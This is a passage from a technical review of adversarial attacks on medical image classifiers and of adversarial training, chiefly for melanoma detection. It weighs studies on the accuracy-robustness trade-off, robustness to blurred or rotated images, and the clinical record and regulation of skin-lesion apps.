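Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a simple task in which accuracy and robustness provably conflict. Each case has one strong clue, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the correct category with probability p, say 95%. Each case also has many faint clues. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct category.

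A single faint clue is right only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the average is right 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the faint clues.

If an attacker can change every value by up to 0.06, the faint clues average 0.03 in the wrong direction, and a classifier that uses only them is right 0.1% of the time. The strong clue shrinks from 1 to 0.94 but keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

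No combination of clues avoids this conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

p / (1 − p) · δ

With p = 0.95, this limit is 19δ. Suppose a classifier makes at most 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases. The strong clue is wrong in about 50 of the 1,000 cases, and the classifier must get at least 40 of those 50 right by following the faint clues instead. An attacker then reverses the faint clues in the other 950 cases. These now look exactly like the 50 cases where the strong clue was wrong, but from the opposite category, so the classifier follows the faint clues at least 80% of the time and gets at least 760 cases wrong. That leaves at most 190 right answers, or 19%. If clean accuracy is 96%, the limit rises to 76%.

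More training data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is part of the invented task. Tsipras and colleagues note that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore the brittle patterns that models use. This is their reply to the objection that a classifier should be able to be both accurate and robust, since people seem to be. The theorem doesn't establish whether skin images resemble the invented task, which depends on whether faint patterns in them contain information about melanoma that the visible ones lack.

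### The cost on medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five public sets of medical images, none of them of skin. They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and trained a Wide-ResNet on each set from scratch, because a network pretrained on everyday photographs would have brought in other features. For every training image that the network classified correctly, they picked a random target category and used 100 steps of PGD, with a budget of four grey levels, to make the network classify the image as that category. They then trained a second network only on these altered images and their new labels.

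The second network was trained on images whose labels would have looked random to a specialist. On unaltered images, it still had a balanced accuracy of 59.2% for bowel tissue and 81.6% for chest X-rays, compared with 11% and 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each category, so a common category can't dominate it.

To measure what a classifier loses without such features, Mouton and colleagues used a form of adversarial training called TRADES. Its loss is

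L = CE(y, f(x)) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ\*) )

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The second measures how far the network's probabilities move when the image is attacked, and β, here 5, weights the second term. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the adversarially trained networks in per cent. AutoAttack had a perturbation budget of four grey levels, the same as in training.

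| Images | Clean | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | 76.1 | 57.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 83.7 | 73.9 |
| Retinal scans | 72.6 | 59.0 |
| CT slices of organs | 73.7 | 67.9 |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.8 | 64.8 |

The same attack reduced the accuracy of the ordinary networks and those trained only on non-robust features to 0%, except that one ordinary network still classified a single breast image correctly.

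Without an attack, the ordinary networks were more accurate than the adversarially trained ones on all five sets, by about 2 to 12 points. Balanced accuracy was 88.6% for the ordinary network and 76.1% for the adversarially trained one on bowel tissue, and 82.9% and 72.6% on retinal scans. Raising the perturbation budget in training to eight grey levels lowered clean accuracy slightly further. The adversarially trained networks did better on most sets when the images were blurred or otherwise degraded.

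This is stronger evidence than the five-network skin benchmark that adversarial training itself lowers ordinary accuracy, because some networks in that benchmark barely learned the task. Mouton and colleagues tried 32 training configurations for each ordinary network and between 12 and 32 for each adversarially trained one, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain the loss. But images of 32 by 32 pixels lose most of their fine detail, and the loss of accuracy could be larger or smaller at the resolution a real skin classifier uses.

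### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

Han and colleagues suspected that part of the loss comes from applying batch normalisation to clean and attacked images together. This rescaling step, which may also have harmed some networks in the skin benchmark, subtracts an average from each value and divides the result by a standard deviation. Suppose a value averages 10 on clean images, with a standard deviation of 2, and 14 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 4. On a clean image, a value of 12 is one standard deviation above average. But if the network pools both kinds of image in equal numbers, the average becomes 12, and normalisation turns the value into zero, which no longer shows that it was high for a clean image.

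To solve this, they gave the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images, which shared all the other weights. During training, each image went through the network in both forms, and they adjusted the weights to reduce the sum of the two losses. The attacks used in training could change each pixel value by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 grey levels.

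Han and colleagues compared ordinary training with two versions of adversarial training, one using a single set of batch-normalization layers and the other using two. On clean knee MRI and lung CT images, the networks with a single set had a clearly lower area under the ROC curve than the ordinarily trained ones. The gap was smaller on a much larger dataset of 191,027 chest X-rays. With two sets of layers, they found no significant difference from ordinary training on any of the three datasets.

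Han and colleagues found no significant difference in performance on their main X-ray test, but they could easily have missed a loss of a few points. The test had only 202 images, and they counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the network with two sets of layers came close to the ordinary one overall but did slightly worse on some conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs.

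The effect of data size is also uncertain. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on handwritten digits when training examples were few and reduced it when they were many. Han and colleagues conclude that large data sets help close the gap. Yet on three X-ray findings, their single-set network did about as well with 10% of the training images as with all of them, while the two-set network kept improving. More data may therefore help mainly when nothing else limits the network's accuracy.

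A bigger problem is that somebody has to choose which layers to use for a new patient. The layers for clean images give the high clean accuracy, but the network learned to resist attacks through the other set. A clinic doesn't know whether an image has been altered, and an attacker would target whichever set the clinic uses. In their main results, Han and colleagues don't report an attack on the network when it uses the clean-image layers. They do report that switching sets changes the loss surface dramatically, and that the surface is less smooth with the clean-image layers. The method may therefore have produced two classifiers that share most of their weights, one accurate and one robust, instead of one that is both.

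Batch normalisation can't explain the whole loss of clean accuracy either. ConvNeXt, the most robust network in the skin benchmark, doesn't use it but still lost 5.4 points.

### A separate budget for each image

Li and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on the fixed perturbation budget. Their method, DPAAT, sets a separate budget for each image instead. They compared it with three other kinds of adversarial training. The table gives average accuracy over six networks, in per cent.

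| Training | Clean | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0 | 12.3 |
| Adversarial, attacked images only | 69.1 | 62.3 |
| Adversarial, clean and attacked images weighted equally | 70.2 | 59.8 |
| AMAT, an earlier method with varying budgets | 69.7 | 61.7 |
| DPAAT | 70.7 | 64.7 |

DPAAT had the best accuracy of the four adversarial methods, both with and without an attack. Adversarial training on attacked images had lowered clean accuracy by 4.8 points, and DPAAT recovered only about a third of that loss. Simply including the clean images in training recovered more than a fifth. The 0.5-point difference in clean accuracy between those two methods is about five images in a test set of 897.

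The varying budgets may not even be the main reason for this gain. Li and colleagues also tested them separately from DPAAT's other component, the penalty on differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. On two networks, the penalty alone gave the higher clean accuracy, while the varying budgets alone gave the higher robust accuracy. (Their printed formula for the penalty has the wrong sign. Minimising it as written would push the two outputs apart.)

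### Features a doctor would recognise

Some clinics might accept lower accuracy in return for decisions they can understand, if the lost accuracy came from patterns that no doctor could see or check. The best evidence for this is the radiologists' ratings in the study by Han and colleagues. Each radiologist scored the saliency maps for 100 images of each type, from 0 (unrelated to the disease) to 5 (pointing to it unambiguously). The table gives the average scores.

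| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial, one set of normalisation layers | Adversarial, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement over ordinary training is large, except for MRI with a single set of layers. Training with random noise doesn't produce the same effect. In a separate test on chest X-rays with one radiologist, the maps scored 1.14 or 1.35 after training with noise, depending on the noise's strength, and 2.14 after adversarial training. The best average in the table is still below 3, which the scale defines as a "definite partial" match with the disease. Han and colleagues leave open whether such maps help doctors make better diagnoses.

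Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested where classifiers put the boundary between two categories, which even a good saliency map doesn't show. They used everyday categories rather than diagnoses. With an image generator, they made 1,008 pictures on which two of four adversarially trained networks disagreed. For example, one network might call a picture a lion while the other called it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for some of the pictures, with ten people judging each one.

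People mostly agreed with one another. The majority choice among the other people predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, while the four networks' answers matched it only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. This comparison makes the networks as a group look worse than they are, because one network in each pair always agrees with the person and the other always disagrees, so their average has to be about 50%. It is more informative that none of the four did better than the others. In a simulation, a network with the same category boundaries as people would have matched their choices about 86% of the time.

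A fairer comparison is with networks that weren't used to make the pictures. On average, 17 other adversarially trained networks agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks didn't agree with people noticeably more often.

These results are compatible with the radiologists' ratings. In earlier work that Reznik and colleagues cite, people tended to agree with an adversarially trained network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Adversarial training seems to make a network's vision more like a human's, but still not very similar. It controls the output only within a small distance of each training image, and doesn't directly constrain where the decision boundary lies beyond that.

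Nobody seems to have run this kind of test on skin lesions. Researchers could generate images of lesions that one adversarially trained classifier labels as melanoma and another labels as benign, then ask dermatologists to judge them. A generated lesion has no biopsy result, so the test would measure how well the classifiers agree with dermatologists, not whether their diagnoses are correct.

### Changing the skin around the lesion

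Some of the patterns that mislead a skin classifier are visible and lie outside the lesion. *CAMEO* cites a study in which a classifier beat a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance even though the lesions had been erased from its training images. After adversarial training, a classifier can still rely on a dark rim left by the instrument or the colour of the surrounding skin, like the ruler in the earlier example.

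*CAMEO* addresses this problem without adversarial training. It uses the classifier's saliency maps to estimate where the lesion is, keeps that area unchanged and repaints the rest with textured artificial skin in one of six tones. It then trains the classifier on the original and repainted images together.

Training with repainted backgrounds had little effect on clean accuracy. On a test set of 342 images, half of them melanomas, the network trained with them reached 83.6% and the same network trained without them reached 84.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over five training runs of each, the network trained with repainted backgrounds was slightly more accurate on average, at 83.6% against 82.7%.

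Under FGSM with ε = 0.01, repainting raised accuracy from 8.5% to 19.3%, so the network still misclassified about four in five images. The ordinary network's accuracy rose with the attack budget, from 8.5% at ε = 0.01 to 37.7% at 0.05 and 50.0% at 0.10. An attack shouldn't weaken as its budget grows, so the single FGSM step probably overshot, and none of these figures reliably measures robustness.

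The results on skin tone are better, but only on artificial images. When the researchers pasted 150 lesions onto backgrounds of six skin tones, the ordinary network changed its answer in 19.8% of cases, and the network trained on repainted backgrounds did so in 5.4%. Random backgrounds that didn't imitate skin tones protected accuracy about as well as realistic ones, so the benefit seems to come simply from varying the background.

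On 100 real images of dark skin, the network trained with repainting was right 66% of the time, compared with 64% for the network trained on the same lesions without repainting. A third network, trained without repainting on all 6,998 available images, most of them not melanomas, reached 82%, but its training data included more than four times as many real lesions. With only 100 test images these figures are uncertain, but they give no reason to prefer artificial backgrounds to more real data.

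### Counting the missed melanomas

Lower accuracy matters to patients mainly because it can cause a classifier to miss cancers. In the study by Li and colleagues, adversarial training on attacked images lowered average clean accuracy by 4.84 percentage points, from 73.96% to 69.12%. Estimating how many more melanomas would be missed as a result requires two assumptions.

The estimate of missed melanomas assumes that melanoma is as common among patients as in the training images that *CAMEO* used, where 774 of 6,998 images, or about 111 per 1,000, were melanomas. It also assumes that accuracy on melanomas equals overall accuracy, both before and after adversarial training. The ordinary classifier would then miss about 29 of the 111 melanomas and the adversarially trained one about 34, so adversarial training would cause roughly five more missed melanomas per 1,000 patients.

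The second assumption is weaker. Li and colleagues tested equal numbers of melanomas, keratoses and moles, so if the whole loss fell on melanomas, accuracy on them would drop by 14.5 points and the classifier would miss 16 more. If it fell entirely on the other two categories, the classifier would miss no more melanomas than before. The number of missed cancers also depends on how common melanoma is among the patients photographed. These images come from specialist collections. If 10 in 1,000 patients had a melanoma, a 4.84-point loss in accuracy on melanomas would mean about one extra missed cancer for every 2,000 patients.

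A clinic could avoid some of these misses by referring patients at a lower predicted probability of melanoma, but more people with harmless moles would then have biopsies. To measure how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, researchers should therefore compare the two classifiers at the same rate of unnecessary referrals and count the melanomas each one misses.

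## Whether the gains carry over to clinical imaging

Researchers who ask whether robustness "transfers" to clinical imaging may be asking any of four questions. Does adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues developed on handwritten digits and everyday photographs, also work on mammograms, X-rays and other scans? Does a network adversarially trained on other images, such as everyday photographs or faces, stay robust after fine-tuning on clinical images? Does training against computed perturbations also help with blur, poor light and a tilted camera? Does it improve outcomes for patients? A good result on one question is only weak evidence on the others.

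### Other kinds of scan

Adversarial training can work on other medical images. It worked on all five of Mouton and colleagues' image sets, though those images were very small.

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Deep Learning Models for Oncologic Images*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) reported gains on three types of scan used in cancer care. They trained a separate classifier for each type, attacked it with three gradient-based methods, and then made it more robust with adversarial training. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent and the largest changes in percentage points.

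| Images | Clean accuracy | Largest drop under attack | Largest gain from adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 75.4 | 49.8 | 42.9 |
| Mammograms | 76.4 | 52.9 | 35.7 |
| MRI | 93.6 | 87.3 | 73.2 |

The retrained classifiers scored at most 68.5%, 59.2% and 79.5% under the most damaging attack. They reached those figures if adversarial training also produced its largest gain against that attack, and may have scored lower if it didn't. Joel and colleagues also found that adversarial training helped less against stronger attacks.

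The perturbation budget was probably about one grey level, because *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, gives almost the same accuracies under attack (25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammograms and 6.4% for MRI) for a budget of 0.004. At one grey level, adversarial training raised the accuracy of Dong and colleagues' skin classifier under AutoAttack by about 39 percentage points. The gains on CT and mammograms were about as large, although the attacks differed.

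Hao, Arefan and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, got much less consistent results on 9,548 mammograms. Of these, 4,346 came from 1,284 women at an unnamed institution and 5,202 from 1,775 patients in a public Chinese database. They retrained only the last convolutional layer and the layers after it in VGG16, a network already trained on everyday photographs, to separate cancers from benign or negative findings. They also proposed their own method, ARFL, which adds a term to the loss. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5.

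| Training | Institution, clean | Institution, attacked | Chinese database, clean | Chinese database, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.692 | 0.588 | 0.649 | 0.415 |
| Attacked images only | 0.617 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.437 |
| Half clean, half attacked | 0.657 | 0.596 | 0.678 | 0.663 |
| Half and half, with ARFL | 0.693 | 0.678 | 0.688 | 0.673 |
| TRADES | 0.637 | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.619 |
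| Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images | 0.541 | 0.547 | 0.547 | 0.555 |

Training on attacked images alone made the networks worse on clean images in both collections, and worse than guessing on the Chinese one. It did not clearly improve results on attacked images either. According to the paper's text, there was a gain on attacked images in the first collection, but its table shows a small loss. Mixing in clean images worked much better on the Chinese mammograms, where the area under the curve on attacked images rose from 0.415 to 0.663 with no loss on clean images.

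Separate normalisation layers, which Han and colleagues had found very helpful, did badly here. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing which set to use on a new image.

Hao and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels, but tested with 0.0001, about a fortieth of a grey level. They chose the test value to keep the changes invisible. An ordinary image file, which has 256 levels, can't store a change that small, and even with 4,096 levels the smallest step would be about 0.00024. The results therefore don't show how the networks would perform under a one-grey-level attack like the one that probably broke the classifiers of Joel and colleagues.

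ARFL's advantage also needs a closer look. Its extra term is supposed to reward features that correlate with the diagnosis:

L_robust = −(1/HW) · Σ σ( |f · y| )

Here f is a value in the network's last feature map, H and W are the map's height and width, y is +1 or −1 for the two diagnoses, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Multiplying f by −1 doesn't change its absolute value, so |f · y| equals |f| and the term, as printed, rewards large feature values regardless of the diagnosis. For example, a feature value of 2 gets the same reward for a cancer as for a healthy breast.

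Large feature values can produce large scores, which can stall PGD, as in the earlier example of the linear classifier with its weights multiplied by 100. Some of ARFL's gain could therefore be gradient masking. Hao and colleagues left other types of attack to future work, so their mammogram results can't rule this out.

### Robustness inherited from another collection

Most clinical developers start from a public network. If that network had already been adversarially trained and stayed robust when adapted, they could avoid much of the work of adversarial training. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* that this could work on everyday images. When they kept a robust network's layers fixed and trained only a new classifier on top, the new model inherited the robustness. When they retrained the whole network, they needed extra measures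 to preserve its robustness.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that adversarially trained networks often reached higher accuracy on a new task than ordinary ones, even though they were less accurate on the original task. This gives some reason to start from an adversarially trained network, but because the result concerns accuracy on unaltered images, it isn't evidence that the finished classifier will resist an attack.

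A little algebra shows when robustness should survive. Suppose that the fixed layers turn a picture into a vector v, and that no allowed perturbation can move v by more than a distance r. The new classifier compares two diagnoses by multiplying v by a list of weights w. A perturbation can then change the gap between the two scores by at most

‖w‖ · r

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. If r is 0.2 and ‖w‖ is 5, the gap can change by at most 1. A lesion that the classifier labels benign by a gap of 3 is safe, but one that it labels benign by a gap of 0.5 may not be.

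This protection could fail on clinical images in two ways. First, adversarial training made r small for everyday photographs, but r may not be as small for dermoscopic images, which look very different. Second, if the fixed layers are better at telling dogs from cars than moles from melanomas, many lesions will have small gaps. The developer can improve the fit by retraining more layers, but ordinary retraining does nothing to keep r small.

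In the mammogram networks of Hao and colleagues, by contrast, most of the layers came from an ordinary network and stayed fixed, so adversarial training could adjust only the last few. This may be why training on attacked images alone did so badly, although the experiment can't confirm it.

Facial images would be a natural place to try inherited robustness, because syndrome tools like that of Hustinx and colleagues reuse much of a face-recognition network. A small r would help even if the original network had learned to recognise people rather than syndromes, because it limits movement in every direction, including the one that affects the diagnosis.

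However, the ArcFace training that Hustinx and colleagues relied on does not limit r. The adversarially trained system in the 2025 face-recognition competition would also have been a poor starting point, because it had barely learned to recognise faces.

To test whether robustness carries over to clinical images, researchers could fine-tune an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of the same network on images from the same patients, once with most layers fixed and once with all layers trainable. Comparing these with a third network that receives full adversarial training on the clinical images would show how much robustness is lost by using the method that requires less computation. Researchers would need to test all the networks with AutoAttack, because accuracy on clean images doesn't measure robustness.

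### Blur, rotation and other ordinary changes

Ordinary changes to an image can make a classifier much less reliable. Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on slides of bowel tissue, where it classified 90.7% of clean test images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 40.2% under random motion blur, 66.0% under defocus, 77.0% under changes in colour saturation, and 62.8% and 76.8% under the two kinds of brightness change. A larger ResNet-50 did better under defocus, at 72.3%, but hardly any better under motion blur, at 40.7%.

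Neither network had gone through adversarial training, so these figures show the size of the problem and not whether adversarial training solves it.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, tested both attacks and ordinary image changes on three networks that respectively detect melanoma in dermoscopic images, grade diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, and detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays. A single PGD step with a budget of two grey levels reduced their accuracy to 10.8%, 19.0% and 64.1%, in that order. Four steps with a budget of four grey levels reduced the accuracy of the first two networks to zero.

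Xu and colleagues then compared standard adversarial training with two variants. The first, MPAdvT, varies the perturbation budget. It attacks each batch of training images with a probability of one half, using a random budget between 0.01 and 0.04 (about 2.5 to 10 grey levels) and between one and five steps.

The other variant, MAAdvT, gives extra attention to images that the network gets wrong even before an attack. Its loss for one image is

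CE(f(x′), y) + λ · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) · (1 − f_y(x))

where x′ is the attacked image, f_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct diagnosis on the clean image, and λ sets the weight of the second part. As in TRADES, KL measures how far the attack moves the network's probabilities. If the network gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, this penalty counts at only a tenth of its full weight. If it gives 0.2, the penalty counts at four-fifths. The penalty asks only for a stable answer. On a misclassified image that can mean a stably wrong one, and it is the first part of the loss that pushes the network towards the right diagnosis.

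The table gives accuracy in per cent. All figures after the first column are for four-step PGD with a budget of four grey levels.

| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Ordinary | Standard adversarial | MPAdvT | MAAdvT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 87.5 | 0.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| Retina | 89.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 31.1 | 34.0 |
| Chest X-ray | 86.5 | 45.0 | 81.6 | 83.9 | not applicable |

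The large recovery on melanoma may have come from the network learning to call almost everything benign. The five clean accuracies that Xu and colleagues report for other melanoma networks all match whole numbers of pictures out of 379, the size of the test set from a public ISIC challenge in 2016. That set has 304 benign lesions and 75 melanomas, so a program that labelled every lesion benign would score 80.2%, exactly the figure for standard adversarial training. If this was the test set, MPAdvT and MAAdvT got only about eight and ten more pictures right, respectively, than such a program would.

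This match doesn't prove that the defended network had stopped finding melanomas. Its clean accuracy, or better still its sensitivity, would show whether it had, but Xu and colleagues report neither. They also report testing the defended networks only with PGD, although they had earlier attacked the ordinary networks with a second method, in which a separate network learns to generate the perturbations.

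To measure the effect of ordinary changes, Xu and colleagues built a collection called Robust-Benchmark from the test images of all three tasks. It covers 14 types of change at five levels of severity, including blur, noise, brightness, rotation, tilt, zoom and even snow, which is hard to imagine in an X-ray room. Each sequence starts with a clean image and continues with altered versions. The score is the flip probability, the share of comparisons in which the network's answer changes from one frame to the next:

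FP = 1/(r(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ [ 1 if f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁), otherwise 0 ]

Here r is the number of sequences, n is the number of frames in each, i indexes the sequences, and j indexes the frames from the second onwards.

With ordinary training, the flip probability was 9.52% for the melanoma network, 12.36% for the retinal network and 38.09% for the chest network. The paper's text reports the 38.09% figure for changes of scale alone, but its table reports it for the whole collection. After MPAdvT, the figures fell to 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3%.

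This result is weaker evidence that adversarial training helps with ordinary variation than it appears, because the flip probability measures how often the network's answer changes between frames, not how often it is wrong. If a network correctly identifies a melanoma in the first of 21 frames but calls it benign in the other 20, its answer changes in only one of 20 comparisons, for a score of 5%. A network that calls every lesion benign never changes its answer, so it gets a perfect score of zero.

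The melanoma network's accuracy under attack was already close to what that program would achieve, and its flip probability of 0.0% under tilt, blur and snow fits the same explanation. The retinal network also had a flip probability of 0.0%, although it misclassified more than two-thirds of the images under attack.

A comparison of undefended melanoma networks has the same weakness. VGG19 kept 52.8% accuracy under PGD, and its answers flipped only 3% as often as those of the melanoma network described above, whose extra modules direct its attention to the lesion. The answers of ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 flipped progressively more often, and their accuracy under PGD fell from 36.2% to 15.3%. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger, more accurate networks are less robust to both kinds of change. But if the test set was the 2016 one, VGG19 got only 12 more pictures right than a program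 that always answers "benign". Its answers may have been steady because it rarely answered "melanoma".

In *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by counting errors. They trained networks of ten designs on small chest X-ray images of children with or without pneumonia. They altered the images in five ways: random noise, higher contrast, rotation by up to 90 degrees, tilt and blur. For each type of change, they replaced some of the training images with altered versions, then tested the networks on images altered in the same way.

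Replacing a fifth of the training images was enough to make the networks much better than ordinary ones at classifying rotated, tilted or blurred X-rays. On unaltered X-rays, they did about as well as the ordinary networks, which had an error rate of 15.3%. The p-value for each of the three comparisons on altered images was 0.000977, or 1/1,024. This is the smallest value that a one-sided test of this kind can give with ten pairs of networks, and it means that all ten designs improved.

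For comparison, Chuah and colleagues also trained the networks on adversarial examples with a budget of eight grey levels. These networks did no better than ordinary ones as more test images were rotated, tilted or blurred, but they did better when noise was added or contrast was changed. The improvement with noise makes sense because noise, like a computed perturbation, changes pixel values without moving anything in the image. Rotation can change pixel values by far more than the training budget allows.

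However, this comparison doesn't fairly test full adversarial training. Chuah and colleagues used an attack called SPSA, which estimates the slopes by trying small random changes instead of computing them, and they don't report how well the trained networks resisted attack. If the training didn't make the networks robust, we could learn little about robust networks from their trouble with blur. Mouton and colleagues verified robustness with AutoAttack and found that adversarial training helped with degraded images on most of their image sets. Together, the two studies suggest that adversarial training has some benefit for noise. Their results conflict for blur and show no sign of a benefit for rotation.

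Real images often have several problems at once. Chuah and colleagues therefore trained networks on a mixture of images, half of them clean and a tenth with each of the five changes. They then gave every test image a 50% chance of each change, so some images had none and some had all five. Compared with ordinary training, the mixture lowered the error rate by 9.9 percentage points on the chest X-rays and 5.2 points on breast ultrasound images.

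For a developer who expects bad photographs and no attacker, this method has the better record so far, and it needs no attack at each training step. However, the developer has to know in advance which changes to expect. A 90-degree rotation is unlikely in a chest X-ray but normal in a close-up of a mole, so skin classifiers might benefit even more. This would still need to be tested on skin images, because Chuah and colleagues used only greyscale images and a single severity of noise, contrast and blur.

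### Do patients benefit?

Robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. A classifier that misses half of all melanomas on ordinary photographs will miss at least half under attack, even if it has been trained to resist attacks. The possible benefit to patients therefore depends first on how accurate the classifier is on unaltered images.

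Many apps for identifying skin lesions perform poorly. HealthDay's *Mobile Apps Rarely Meet Thresholds for Identifying Skin Lesions* (2026) describes a Northwestern University test of ten apps on photographs of 193 patients, each with one lesion and a diagnosis confirmed under the microscope. The researchers wanted an app to flag at least 90% of the cancerous and precancerous lesions and to clear at least 80% of the others. Two apps met the first target, one met the second, and none met both.

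According to International Business Times' *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test*, the set contained 83 cancerous or precancerous lesions, including 20 melanomas, and 110 benign ones. The app with the lowest detection rate, 42.2%, found only 35 of the 83. One app missed all 20 melanomas, so an adversarial attack could not have made it miss more. Two apps caught all 20, but their specificities for melanoma were 13.9% and 14.5%, so they correctly cleared only 24 and 25 of the other 173 lesions and raised false alarms for the rest.

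Results at home could be even worse, because trained clinic staff took the study's photographs. People with darker skin were also under-represented. Six of the 16 apps that first qualified for the study had disappeared from the market by April 2026, so a robustness test of a particular app could go out of date just as quickly.

Professional tools can do much better. HealthDay (2026) reports on a study of DERM+, a device that reads dermoscopic images. Clinics recruited patients with a lesion already selected for biopsy and photographed it through a lens attached to a phone. Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026) gives detection rates of 93.7% for melanoma, 100% for squamous cell carcinoma and 99.2% for basal cell carcinoma. The images were unperturbed and all came from one model of iPhone with one model of lens, so the results can't show how DERM+ would handle perturbed images or the varied cameras that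 patients use.

Good detection does not guarantee better health. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports on a Dutch trial that gave some of the nearly 20,000 members of one health insurance plan free access to a skin-assessment app. Over a year, doctors diagnosed skin cancer no more often in people with the app than in people without it, but people with the app made more visits for benign lesions. Since access to the app had no measurable effect on diagnoses, the effect of training its classifier differently would probably be very hard to detect in a similar trial.

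No prospective study of an adversarially trained diagnostic classifier seems to have been published. The closest evidence is a test by Han and colleagues on chest X-rays from another institution, where their adversarially trained network performed nearly as well as the ordinary one. This suggests that adversarial training sacrifices little performance, but it doesn't show that patients benefit.

A study comparing an adversarially trained skin classifier with an ordinary one would need many melanomas. If a classifier's true detection rate is 90%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 6.7 percentage points with 20 melanomas, the number in the Northwestern test, and 1.5 points with 400. The smaller study could not reliably detect the five-point loss on clean images that is typical of adversarial training. Showing each lesion to both classifiers would make the comparison more precise,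 and researchers could measure robustness by perturbing copies of the same images, without putting any patient at risk.

Developers have had little outside pressure to run such studies. HealthDay's *AAD* (March 2024) reported that none of the 41 AI dermatology apps in a review had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026) reports that most dermatology apps in Europe lack clinical validation. Murad Alam, senior author on the Northwestern study, thinks the results were poor partly because developers have little reason to work hard when no regulator sets a minimum standard. He and his colleagues suggest that regulators could test the apps and publish which ones perform well.

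The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, a group that included many medical devices, to take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. It doesn't specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. It also doesn't require adversarial training, so a developer might try to comply with image hashes or a program that detects altered pictures instead.
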